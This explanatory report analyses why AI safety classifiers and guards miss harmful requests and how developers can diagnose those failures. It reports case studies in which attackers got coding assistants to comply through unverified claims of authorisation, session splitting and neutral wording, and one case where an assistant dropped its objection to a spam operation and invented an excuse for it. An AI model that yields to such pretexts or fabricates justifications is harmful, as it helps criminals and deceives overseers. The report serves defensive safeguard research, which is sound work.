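A classifier can miss an attack just because the prompt is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were probes, which read Gemini's internal numbers. The researchers trained nearly all the classifiers on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks and on attacks placed among large amounts of computer code, in prompts of up to nearly a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

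| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
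| Probe that adds up the highest scores from 20 separate scorers | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores *s* of all *n* tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Suppose each of 200 harmful tokens scores 4, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (800 − 300) / 500, or 1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 200 tokens still score 4, but the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't flag it.

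Taking the highest score avoids this problem but can block harmless prompts, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens may score high by accident. The probe with 20 scorers missed none of the long attacks, so a tester who used only harmful prompts would have ranked it first. But it also blocked 82.1% of the long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in practice. A matched test includes a harmless version to catch this kind of error.

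The short and long attacks contained different requests, so these comparisons are between groups rather than matched pairs. A difference in subject is still unlikely to explain a rise from 13.7% to 99.1%, especially since other probes caught nearly all the same long attacks.

Two other test sets came closer to a matched design, because the researchers built them from the short attacks. They made one by applying published jailbreak methods to those attacks. The ten-token probe, which they chose for further experiments, missed 8.6% of the attacks in their original form but only 2.4% in jailbreak form. This suggests that the probe may respond partly to the jailbreak form itself. Harmless prompts in jailbreak form would have shown whether it does, but the test data had none.

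For the other set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of stories, and the same probe missed 42.5% of them. The team had used an automated search to improve the rewriting instructions, but the model wrote each story only once and did not revise it after a block. A safeguard can therefore miss far more requests in the form it receives than in plain words, even when nobody has adjusted a particular request in response to its verdict.

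The researchers work for Google, and their findings shaped the probes that the company now uses in Gemini. That interest is a reason for caution about their claim that the best probes perform about as well as classifiers that cost far more to run, but it gives little reason to doubt the failures they report. They also acknowledge that many of their results have large error bars.

### Data files and changed scenes

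Scientific data files are harder still, because a classifier may need expertise to recognize the harm. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open guards in 2026 on 33 tasks with a hidden biological threat and 40 routine research tasks. The testers pasted each task's data, such as genetic sequences, into the prompt. Each guard classified each task three times, and the majority result counted. LatchBio makes software for biologists and used its own benchmark, so it has an interest in the benchmark's reputation and in guards that don't flag routine research.

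Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but it also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks (55%). With so few tasks, a guard that couldn't tell threats from routine work would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Its category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on routine work and only 3 times on threats. It mostly caught the threats under a category for the abuse of code, perhaps because the prompts contained scripts and data files. These catches seem to depend on the form of the prompt, so the guard could miss the same threat if it arrived without a script.

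At the other extreme, Nemotron caught 9% of the threats and allowed 88% of the routine work. (LatchBio gives Nemotron's overall accuracy as about 28%, but those two figures imply about 52%.) Mistral's Shieldstral gave a randomly chosen threat a higher score than a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time. LatchBio concludes that Shieldstral tends to score threats lower than routine tasks, but with only 73 tasks, 41% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Either way, no score threshold would make Shieldstral useful on these tasks.

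Five of the six guards blocked routine tasks involving *Salmonella*, a malaria control method, a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a meningitis virus. LatchBio suspects the guards respond to the names of diseases. It didn't test this, but a matched test could, by changing only the name in each task.

On some long sequences, WildGuard stopped classifying and repeated the same line or printed strings of genetic letters. As with the guards that answered requests, the code that reads the output then has no verdict to act on.

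Some of the threats the guards missed may have been outside their scope. LatchBio gave two of the guards a written biosecurity policy. The other four used their own categories, and of these only Llama Guard 4's explicitly mention biological weapons. LatchBio tested only input classifiers, so the results don't show what a full set of safeguards would let through.

A biologist has to analyse a genetic sequence before stating plainly what it does, so the plain version of the request contains expert knowledge that the original didn't. If a guard catches the plain version but misses the file containing the sequence, it may be able to recognise the danger but not to work out what the sequence does. Training the guard on more descriptions of dangerous biology would not fix that, but a specialised tool that screens sequences might.

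Image classifiers can similarly miss the same harmful content when its surroundings change. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on about 36,000 generated images that they should have flagged, with varied scenes. Individual classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the images with nude and sexual content. In the paper's example, most classifiers detect a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one in a group of clothed people.

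This comes close to the matched test, with the empty scene as the plain version. The harmless version would be the same group with everyone dressed. An ordinary prompt can produce a crowded scene, so these failures needed no adaptation to a particular classifier. But Xie and colleagues then trained a language model on the failures to rewrite new prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. An ordinary weakness can therefore become the starting point for a deliberate attack, so it is worth repairing before anyone exploits it.

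### When test prompts leak into training data

One reason a developer's pre-release tests may miss such weaknesses is that the training data included the test prompts or very similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In benchleaking, the test examples enter the training data, so the score partly measures memorization. In benchmaxxing, a developer trains on material made to resemble the test without including its examples.

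Suppose a guard catches 60% of harmful prompts it has never seen and every one it saw in training. If half the test prompts leaked, it will catch 80% of the test:

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-L) \times \text{true rate} + L \times 100\%$$

Here *L* is the share of test prompts that leaked. The measured rate rises in a straight line with *L*, while the guard still catches only 60% of new prompts. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found a similar effect in a model trained on computer code, whose score rose almost in a straight line as the share of the test set added to its training data increased from 20% to 100%. The paper also found data leakage in 57% of the language-model security papers it reviewed.

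A test can mislead even if it shares no prompts with the training set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the ROC-AUC was 99.6%. When Fomin held out one collection at a time and tested on it, the ROC-AUC fell to 91.2%. This means a random harmless prompt scored as more harmful than a random harmful one in about 9% of pairs, instead of 0.4%.

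The likely reason is that several collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A probe could learn that prompts formatted like business emails are safe and prompts formatted like a certain jailbreak collection are not, without learning much about harm. Another classifier, which Fomin trained to identify a prompt's collection, was right 96.6% of the time, which supports this explanation. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, but the code is public, so others can check the result.

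Common checks for leakage catch only some of this. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guard's training data with its tests and found no shared sequence of ten or more words. That is good evidence against copying, but the check would miss a paraphrase. *StepGuard* (2026) measured similarity of meaning instead, then removed training examples that involved tools similar to those in the tests and retrained the guard. The guard's performance didn't systematically fall, which is stronger evidence because retraining tests whether the overlap mattered. Kramár and colleagues took the simplest precaution and excluded the 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts that matched requests in the short training data.

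Young suggests that leakage may explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop on new prompts, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. A useful test would be to reword the public prompts while keeping their subjects and directness the same. If the guard still caught about 91% of the harmful ones, memorised wording would be a poor explanation for the drop, and the unusual framing of the new prompts a better one.

A matched test can also mislead if the plain version was in the classifier's training data. An investigator who takes the plain version from a public benchmark may see it blocked only for that reason. They would then wrongly conclude that the classifier missed the original request because of its form, when it barely recognises the subject. Investigators should therefore write new plain versions. If the classifier catches the benchmark's wording but misses three new ones, it needs more training on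 the subject.

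## Recognising an attacker who adapts to the safeguard

When a matched test shows that the form of a request hid its harm, the investigator still has to find out whether the user chose that form in response to blocks. A user who did will probably look for another form after a repair, so blocking one version of the technique won't work for long.

### Four kinds of user who get through

A user who adapts to the safeguard watches what it blocks and changes the next request accordingly. Other users do not adapt. Some just ask for what they want, which can work even against companies that invest heavily in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that coverage can be uneven within a single category of misuse, and that systems answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. Some users retry with small changes that follow no pattern until a request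 gets through, and others copy a method they found on a forum or bought.

| User | What the log usually shows | What usually happens after the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asks | One request in ordinary words, with no earlier blocks | Similar plain requests also get through |
| Retries without learning | Many blocks, with no direction in the changes or the scores | The safeguard blocks most other harmful requests |
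| Copies a known method | Success within a few attempts; unrelated accounts send similar text | The method works on other requests until the developer blocks it |
| Adapts to this safeguard | Changes that follow blocks, often over many attempts | The method works on other requests, and a new version appears after a repair |

Simple asking and blind retrying both lead to ordinary misses. Copying is harder to classify because it depends on which product the method's inventor developed it against. If it was this safeguard, the copier benefits from someone else's adaptive evasion, but if it was a different product, nobody tailored the request to this safeguard, so the miss is ordinary.

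Adapting doesn't require skill. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes two cases, both from the security company Gambit Security, in which attackers falsely claimed that their work was authorised. The operator of Zerofot, a scheme for collecting passwords and access keys, told OpenAI's coding tool Codex from the start that the work was for an authorised security exercise. A suspected ransomware operator made the claim only after Claude refused to continue because the system was live and its owner had not clearly authorised the work. The operator opened a new session, added a single sentence claiming to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. Only the ransomware operator is known to have changed a request in response to a refusal, so only that case clearly fits the definition of adaptive evasion.

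### Why many attempts prove little

A user can get past a safeguard after many blocks without adapting to it. If a safeguard misses a certain kind of harmful request 2% of the time, a user who sends 50 such requests independently, learning nothing from the blocks, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98^50). Even a run of 100 blocks isn't convincing evidence of adaptation, because about 13% of users who kept retrying at these odds would meet at least 100 blocks before their first success (0.98^100). Investigators also see a biased selection of users, because they usually start from a harmful answer and work backwards. If 300 people each made 50 attempts, about 190 would get through, and each of their logs would show persistence followed by success.

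The attempts after the first success are better evidence of whether the user has a method. A user who got lucky still has only a 2% chance of getting each new harmful request through. If four of the next five get through, and each is about something different, the user almost certainly has a method that works, because luck would produce a result at least that good less than once in a million times. The results could look the same if the user had copied the method or found a wording by accident and kept it, so the earlier attempts are better evidence of where the method came from.

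### Changes that follow blocks

A person who adapts keeps the same goal but changes the form of a request when it fails. The investigator can therefore compare what a user does after a block with what the same user does after an answer. If a user changes the form of the next request after 18 of 20 blocks but only 3 of 20 answers, the changes are clearly linked to the blocks. A user who does so after 18 of 20 blocks and 17 of 20 answers seems to rewrite everything, perhaps with software that rewords each request.

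Harmless users also reword requests after a block. A virology student whose question is wrongly blocked will probably explain it differently, perhaps several times. A developer who searches all traffic for people who reword after blocks will find many such students, so the search can't identify misuse by itself. It becomes useful once someone has confirmed that the user was asking for harmful help.

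An attacker's attempts may be spread across sessions or accounts. In the ransomware case, the refusal and the success were in different sessions, so an investigator who read only the successful one would see someone who claimed permission and got help, and would miss what had changed between the two. When a person moves between accounts, one account's last blocked request may reappear, slightly altered, as the first request from a new account an hour later. Shared payment details or network addresses can help link the accounts, but many people in an office or university share an address, and two strangers who copied the same forum post will send similar text. The link is much stronger if the second account continues from where the first one stopped, including changes that nobody had published.

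A new variant that appears soon after a developer blocks a technique may also mean that someone noticed the block and worked around it, but new variants appear without repairs too. Suppose they appear at random, once every 20 days on average. The chance of seeing at least one in the two days after a repair is then about 10%, so a single quick variant is weak evidence. The probability that this would happen by chance after each of three separate repairs is only about 1 in 1,200.

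A classifier retrained as part of a repair may start to flag variants that people were already using, which can make it look as if attackers adapted to the repair. Running the new classifier over traffic from the weeks before it was deployed shows which variants are new.

### A test for falling scores

Someone who is learning how to avoid a classifier may send requests that score lower and lower. Take an invented user who makes eight attempts to get the same harmful help from a system that blocks scores of 0.50 or more:

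| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Verdict | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block | Allow |

The scores seem to fall, but eight scores can do that by chance. The Mann–Kendall test, a standard test for trends, checks this using only the order of the scores. It compares each score with every later one and counts how often the later score is higher and how often it is lower.

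The investigator should leave out attempt 8. The user stopped at the first success, and a success is by definition a score below the threshold, so the last score had to be lower than all the blocked ones even if the user had learned nothing. The seven blocked attempts form 21 pairs. The later score is higher in two of them (attempts 2 and 3, and attempts 5 and 6) and lower in the other 19:

$$S = \text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs} = 2 - 19 = -17$$

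A value of −21 would mean that every score was lower than the one before, and a value near 0 would mean no trend. Seven different scores can appear in 5,040 orders, all equally likely if there is no trend. Only 27 have two or fewer rising pairs, so chance would produce a fall this consistent about once in 190 sequences. Including attempt 8 would have given about once in 1,150, which greatly overstates the evidence.

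A result that chance would produce once in 190 times is fairly strong evidence about a user the investigator already suspected. It is much weaker if the developer found the user by running the test on everyone. Among 10,000 users with seven blocked attempts and no real trend, about 54 would have scores that fell at least this consistently.

Scores can fall for reasons other than evasion. If the developer replaced the classifier between attempts 3 and 4, the old and new scores may not be comparable, so engineers should rescore all the attempts with one version. The user may also have dropped the most dangerous part of the request and asked for something milder, in which case the lower score is correct. The matched test can distinguish a milder request from evasion. If plain versions of attempts 1 and 7 get about the same score, the request stayed equally harmful and only its form changed.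 If the plain version of attempt 7 scores much lower, the user was asking for something less harmful.

The absence of a trend is weak evidence that nobody adapted. Users normally see only whether a request succeeded, so they can't tell a score of 0.90 from one of 0.55. A person might try six quite different approaches that all score about 0.90 and then find one that scores 0.20. They would have learned which approaches to abandon, but the rank test would not detect a trend.

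### What a clean log can hide

An attacker can learn elsewhere how to evade the safeguard. They may practise on a different system, spread the attempts across many accounts so that each is blocked only once or twice, or buy a ready-made method. The developer's log then shows an account that succeeded at once, as it would for someone who simply asked.

Attackers can practise cheaply on some systems. The attacks on Fable 5 reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* were part of a larger test of four leading models, which used combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at a cost of roughly $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278. Random combinations of techniques, with no human guidance, produced 63 of the Grok jailbreaks and 18 of the Gemini ones.

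GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both withstood the same search, from which FAR.AI infers that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,200. This suggests that practising with public techniques on a weakly protected system is poor preparation for attacking a strongly protected one. When a user suddenly succeeds against a system that fails against hundreds of combinations of public techniques, the user may well have copied one. If the system withstands them all, copying is less likely, and the investigator should look harder for private preparation or for a fault that earlier checks missed. Copying is still possible, because FAR.AI's count leaves out public methods that work on only a few requests.

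Stolen access keys make it harder to link accounts. Zerofot searched files left exposed online for keys to AI services, cloud services and servers, and checked which keys worked. Help Net Security reports that Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys of various kinds in about seven weeks. An attacker with many stolen keys could make each attempt from a different customer's account. The developer would see a few isolated blocks among much legitimate work, and banning those accounts would punish the victims of the theft.

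A developer can recover some of this evidence by searching blocked requests from every account for text or structure that resembles the successful request. They can also search public forums and ask other developers whether they have seen the method. If nothing turns up, the investigator can report finding no evidence of adaptation, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody adapted.

### What attackers typed

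Files from attackers' own computers show attempts that one company's log can't, including those made after the attackers gave up on that company's product. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analysed such files in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). It studied prompt logs and other traces from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

Talos found that, most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Attackers often said they owned the target. Others said they were taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other techniques designed to trick the models. A few attackers used methods that required more planning, such as spreading a task over several sessions, saving a general claim of permission for later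 use, or describing each step in neutral language so that no single request looked like part of an attack.

In several cases, the attacker responded to an objection. One person used an AI assistant to run a bulk email operation, and the assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages. The operator replied that they were former users. The names of the mailing lists suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the assistant withdrew its objection and made up an excuse for the names. The operator had changed their approach in response to a safeguard, and it worked, but they only had to make one unverified claim.

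Other attackers had less success. One user, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model kept objecting, even after the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines, but by then it had already written the basic tool. Another attacker spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The developer of the model that refused would see only refusals in its log, and might count the case as a success for the safeguard.

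Talos describes only about ten cases, chosen to cover the range of what it found rather than at random. It doesn't give the total number of attackers or prompts, so "most of the time" can't be converted into a percentage. Some cases also don't show how someone got past a safeguard. In one, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversations. In another, the conversations didn't connect the AI to the main criminal operation. Some of the people may also have been legitimate security testers, which Talos acknowledges is hard to determine.

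How Talos obtained the files matters even more. The hackers had exposed them by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). People who leave their prompt logs open to the internet are probably less careful than average, and careful attackers seem more likely to study a safeguard before trying to beat it. If Talos had chosen ten attackers at random and none had used a sophisticated technique, as many as 26% of all attackers could still be using one, at the 95% confidence level. Because the actual sample probably favours careless attackers, the true share could be higher.

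The study is still good evidence that plain claims of permission often work, because it contains several clear examples involving different models and kinds of crime. Gambit's cases support the same conclusion, though they also come from attackers who left traces. Both sets of cases mostly concern hacking and fraud, where the same request can come from a criminal or a professional tester, and a false claim of permission is hard to check. They provide little evidence about requests for help with biological weapons, where such a claim should count for much less.

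### What expert testers can do

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against people trying to adapt to them. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, covers thousands of hours of red-teaming against separate input and output classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues later tested that design further, along with three newer ones. They asked participants, who could earn bounties, to find one method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

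| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in this testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
| Final version, with a probe as its first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

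The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters between the first and last systems, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties partway through. The improvement is plausible, since the newer designs address weaknesses the researchers had identified, but these counts alone don't establish how large it is.

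According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty testing had missed these attacks. The result of "none" for the final version comes from the same kind of testing, so it shows that attacks are hard to find but doesn't rule them out.

The average of 27 hours comes from testers' own reports and includes only successful attempts, which makes success look quicker than it was for the group as a whole. For the final system, the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. A skilled or lucky attacker might therefore succeed in about 30 hours, while a group of attackers might need a total closer to 1,736 hours for each such discovery.

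This testing also suggests that adaptation appears in a log as a large number of attempts. The testers of the final system made about 114 attempts an hour, which would come to about 3,400 in 30 hours at that pace. An attacker who did this on the live product would be hard to overlook, just as UK AISI's late attacks on OpenAI's safeguards set off many flags. If an account succeeds on its third attempt against such a system, the attacker probably developed or found the method elsewhere.

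Even a successful attack may give the user a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, both normally and with two methods that attackers had used to hide requests and answers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The large difference between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

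UK AISI measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they needed more than seven hours to break the later one because they had to develop a new attack. Anyone could therefore have beaten the earlier system by copying a known attack, while beating the later one required adaptation. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the second one.

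Two systems aren't enough to establish a trend. Davies said in his talk that some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, so a comparison between two other systems could have shown a much smaller improvement, or none. The institute's later results don't extend the series, because its six-hour effort on GPT-5.5 concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. When the institute published the trends report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

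Expert hours may become a worse measure of difficulty as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do most of the searching, breaking a safeguard that once took an expert seven hours might take much less of the expert's time, even though the number of attempts stays high. Counting attempts as well as hours would help a developer tell whether the safeguard has become weaker or the attack more automated.

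### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Talos and Gambit show what some real attackers do when an easy method works. This is compatible with the expert tests, which show what capable people can do when easy methods fail. The safeguards also differed, since the attackers in the Talos cases were mostly trying to persuade models not to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers faced classifiers designed for a narrow set of very dangerous requests. The Talos cases don't show that attackers can't adapt, because most of those attackers had little reason to try anything harder.

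An investigator should therefore consider the protection on a route when interpreting a clean log. Suppose 80% of the people who get through without adapting leave a clean log, compared with 40% of those who adapt. The rest of each group leave failed attempts in the log. These figures and the starting shares in the table are invented.

| | Weakly protected requests | Strongly protected requests |
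|---|---|---|
| Share of successful users who adapted | 10% | 60% |
| Share who adapted, among those with clean logs | 5% | 43% |

For weakly protected requests, 4 of every 100 successful users would have adapted and left a clean log, while 72 would have left one without adapting, so the investigator can reasonably treat a clean log as an ordinary miss. For strongly protected requests, the numbers would be 24 and 32. A clean log then gives little indication of whether the user adapted, so it is worth searching other accounts for earlier versions of the request before deciding how broad the repair should be.

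## Choosing the order of the checks

The best order for the checks depends on how long each one takes and how likely each cause is. Searching other accounts for signs of adaptation can take days, while comparing requests with classifier decisions on each route might take an hour. An investigator who starts with the search may spend days on it before discovering a coverage gap. But starting with the quickest check can also waste time if the cause it looks for is very unlikely.

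### Probability divided by cost

In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995), Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse described a simple rule for repairing faulty devices. The repairer divides the probability of each possible cause by the cost of checking for it, then runs the checks from the highest result to the lowest. Lín (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation*, traces the rule to work by Smith in 1956 and Bellman in 1957.

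*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) lists the assumptions behind this way of ordering the checks. There is exactly one cause, each check settles whether its cause is present, the time and money a check takes don't depend on what came before it, and the investigator gathers no other evidence during the checks.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of cause *i* and *c*ᵢ the cost of checking for it. If cause *i* is the real one, the investigator pays for every check up to and including check *i*, so the expected cost is

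$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_i)$$

To prove the rule, take two neighbouring checks, A and B, and let *C* be the cost of everything before them. Their causes contribute these amounts to the expected cost:

$$\text{A first: } p_A(C + c_A) + p_B(C + c_A + c_B)$$

$$\text{B first: } p_B(C + c_B) + p_A(C + c_A + c_B)$$

Swapping A and B doesn't change the contribution of any other cause. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p*_B *c*_A − *p*_A *c*_B, which is negative when *p*_A / *c*_A is larger than *p*_B / *c*_B. Running the check with the higher ratio first therefore gives a lower expected cost. Any order that isn't descending by this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeated swaps lead to the descending order, so no other order has a lower expected cost.

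When there is only one cause to repair, the expected repair cost is the same whichever check comes first. A team has no reason to put off testing the classifier just because retraining it would be expensive.

Here is an invented example with four causes:

| Cause | Probability | Hours to check | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Misconfiguration | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
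| Ordinary miss | 0.40 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive evasion | 0.15 | 30 | 0.005 |

The table already lists the checks in the best order. Its expected time is 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 11 + 0.15 × 41, or 11.4 hours. The reverse order takes about 38 hours. Checking the causes from most to least probable takes 13.8 hours.

More than half of the 11.4 hours comes from cases of adaptive evasion, in which the investigator runs all four checks. If the list of causes were complete, ruling out the other three would be enough to identify adaptation, and skipping the last check would cut the expected time to 6.9 hours. But the list may not be complete, and the last check, the search for adaptation, also shows which accounts and variants the repair has to cover.

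### Updating the order when the logs point to an attacker

Suppose the investigator notices that the user changed the form of the request after nearly every block. Suppose also that this pattern is 30 times as likely if the cause is adaptive evasion as it is under any of the other three causes. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each cause by how likely the evidence is under that cause, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

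$$P(\text{adaptive evasion} \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{30 \times 0.15}{30 \times 0.15 + 1 \times 0.85} = \frac{4.5}{5.35} \approx 0.84$$

| Cause | Probability after seeing the pattern | Hours to check | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 0.05 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Adaptive evasion | 0.84 | 30 | 0.028 |
| Misconfiguration | 0.04 | 2 | 0.019 |
| Ordinary miss | 0.07 | 8 | 0.009 |

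The check for adaptive evasion moves from last place to second. The new order should take 30.4 hours on average, compared with 35.5 for the old one. The check for a coverage gap stays first because it takes only an hour, even though the probability of a gap is now 5%.

The order depends on how strongly the pattern points to adaptation. The check for adaptive evasion moves ahead of the check for an ordinary miss only if the pattern is more than 10 times as likely with adaptation as without it. It passes the misconfiguration check at a factor of 20 and reaches first place at 50. A factor of 5 would still raise the probability of adaptation from 0.15 to 0.47, but the check would stay last because it takes so long. Investigators can easily overestimate this factor, since people who aren't adapting also reword blocked requests.

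Breese and Heckerman also give a method for deciding whether to look for such evidence before the first check. The investigator works out the best order for each possible finding, averages the expected times, and adds the time spent looking. Suppose searching the user's history would reveal the pattern in 60% of adaptive cases and 2% of others. The average is then about 10.9 hours, compared with 11.4 without the search, so the search is worthwhile only if it takes less than about half an hour.

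### Where the starting probabilities come from

No one appears to have published how often each cause explains the failure of a deployed AI safeguard. OpenAI has described the kinds of repair that followed UK AISI's reports, but not how many there were of each. Research on AI failures in general is also at an early stage. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) states that the field lacks a comprehensive classification of failures based on real incidents, and sets out to build one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also sorts incidents by cause. Its separate classes include an outdated document index and a model whose answers changed after a provider's update.

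The closest published counts are of reliability failures. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. They traced about 60% to the software that runs the models and about 20% to infrastructure, such as faulty servers. About 40% of the software incidents were timeouts, which would be roughly a quarter of the total. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source models reported, and found that the main problems were in the surrounding software, configuration and deployment rather than in the models.

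These studies make it plausible that faults around the classifier are common, but their percentages are poor starting probabilities for safeguard failures. About 74% of the Microsoft incidents produced a general server error, which is easy to notice. A safeguard that lets a harmful request through usually produces a normal answer and no error. Ranganathan and colleagues also recorded only one cause per incident, the one that appeared earliest in its summary, so their percentages can't show how often causes occur together.

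Failure rates from tests can't show which kind of request causes the most failures in real use either. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that every model it tested failed more often on ambiguous prompts than on deliberate attacks, and took this as a sign that most risk in real use comes from ambiguous requests. But the share of failures also depends on how many requests of each kind people send. If 10% of 1,000 ambiguous requests fail and 5% of 3,000 attacks succeed, the attacks cause 150 of the 250 failures.

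A developer can instead count its own past incidents. Suppose four of its ten incidents were coverage gaps, three were misconfigurations and three were ordinary misses. Using these shares directly would give adaptive evasion a probability of zero, and by Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. A common remedy is to add one to each count, which raises that probability to 1 in 14. The counts may still be biased towards causes that the team knows how to find.

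The order in the example doesn't require accurate probabilities, because the costs differ so much. It changes only if misconfiguration is more than twice as likely as a coverage gap, an ordinary miss is more than four times as likely as misconfiguration, or adaptive evasion is more than 3.75 times as likely as an ordinary miss. A team that can rule out all three knows enough to choose the order.

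### When the rule's assumptions fail

A safeguard can have several faults at once, and one careless release can cause more than one of them. Lín shows that when faults depend on each other in this way, finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every long list. But a list of seven causes has only 5,040 possible orders, which a computer can compare directly. The investigator should finish the check in progress even after finding a fault, because there may be others.

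Lín describes a method for cases where some checks, such as the three-point replay, can find more than one cause. After each check that fails to find the cause, the method updates the probabilities and picks the remaining check with the highest ratio. If there is only one cause, this method never costs more than four times as much as the best order, and similar methods usually come much closer in practice.

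Checks can also share preparation. If an engineer spends an hour and a half building a closed copy of the system to compare settings, the matched test on the classifier can use the same copy, so it takes less time. The ratios then need recalculating.

A check may also be inconclusive. Suppose the comparison of settings finds only 70% of misconfigurations, perhaps because some settings are hard to read from the running system. In the example, the probability of misconfiguration is about 27% after the investigator has ruled out a coverage gap. If the comparison finds nothing, that probability falls only to about 10%. Repeating the comparison would probably miss the same settings, so if the later checks also find nothing, the investigator should check for misconfiguration again with a different method.

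The rule also doesn't account for evidence that disappears, such as expiring logs. Copying the logs and settings takes minutes and makes every later check possible, so it should come first even though it can't identify a cause by itself.

### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

If the product is still giving harmful answers, the team should usually contain the problem before diagnosing it. In the example, diagnosis takes 11.4 hours on average, so a route that gives ten harmful answers an hour would give about 114 more in that time.

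Engineers who run online services routinely work this way. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents studied at Microsoft, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers under time pressure often restored an earlier version instead to get the service working again.

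Containing a safeguard failure is harder before the team knows the cause, because the right measure can depend on it. Lowering the threshold does nothing on a route where the classifier doesn't run. Suspending one account doesn't stop other people from using the same gap. Closing the route works for nearly every cause, but it also cuts off everyone who uses it harmlessly. A compromise is to block only the feature or subject involved, or to send those requests to a less capable model, until the team knows more.

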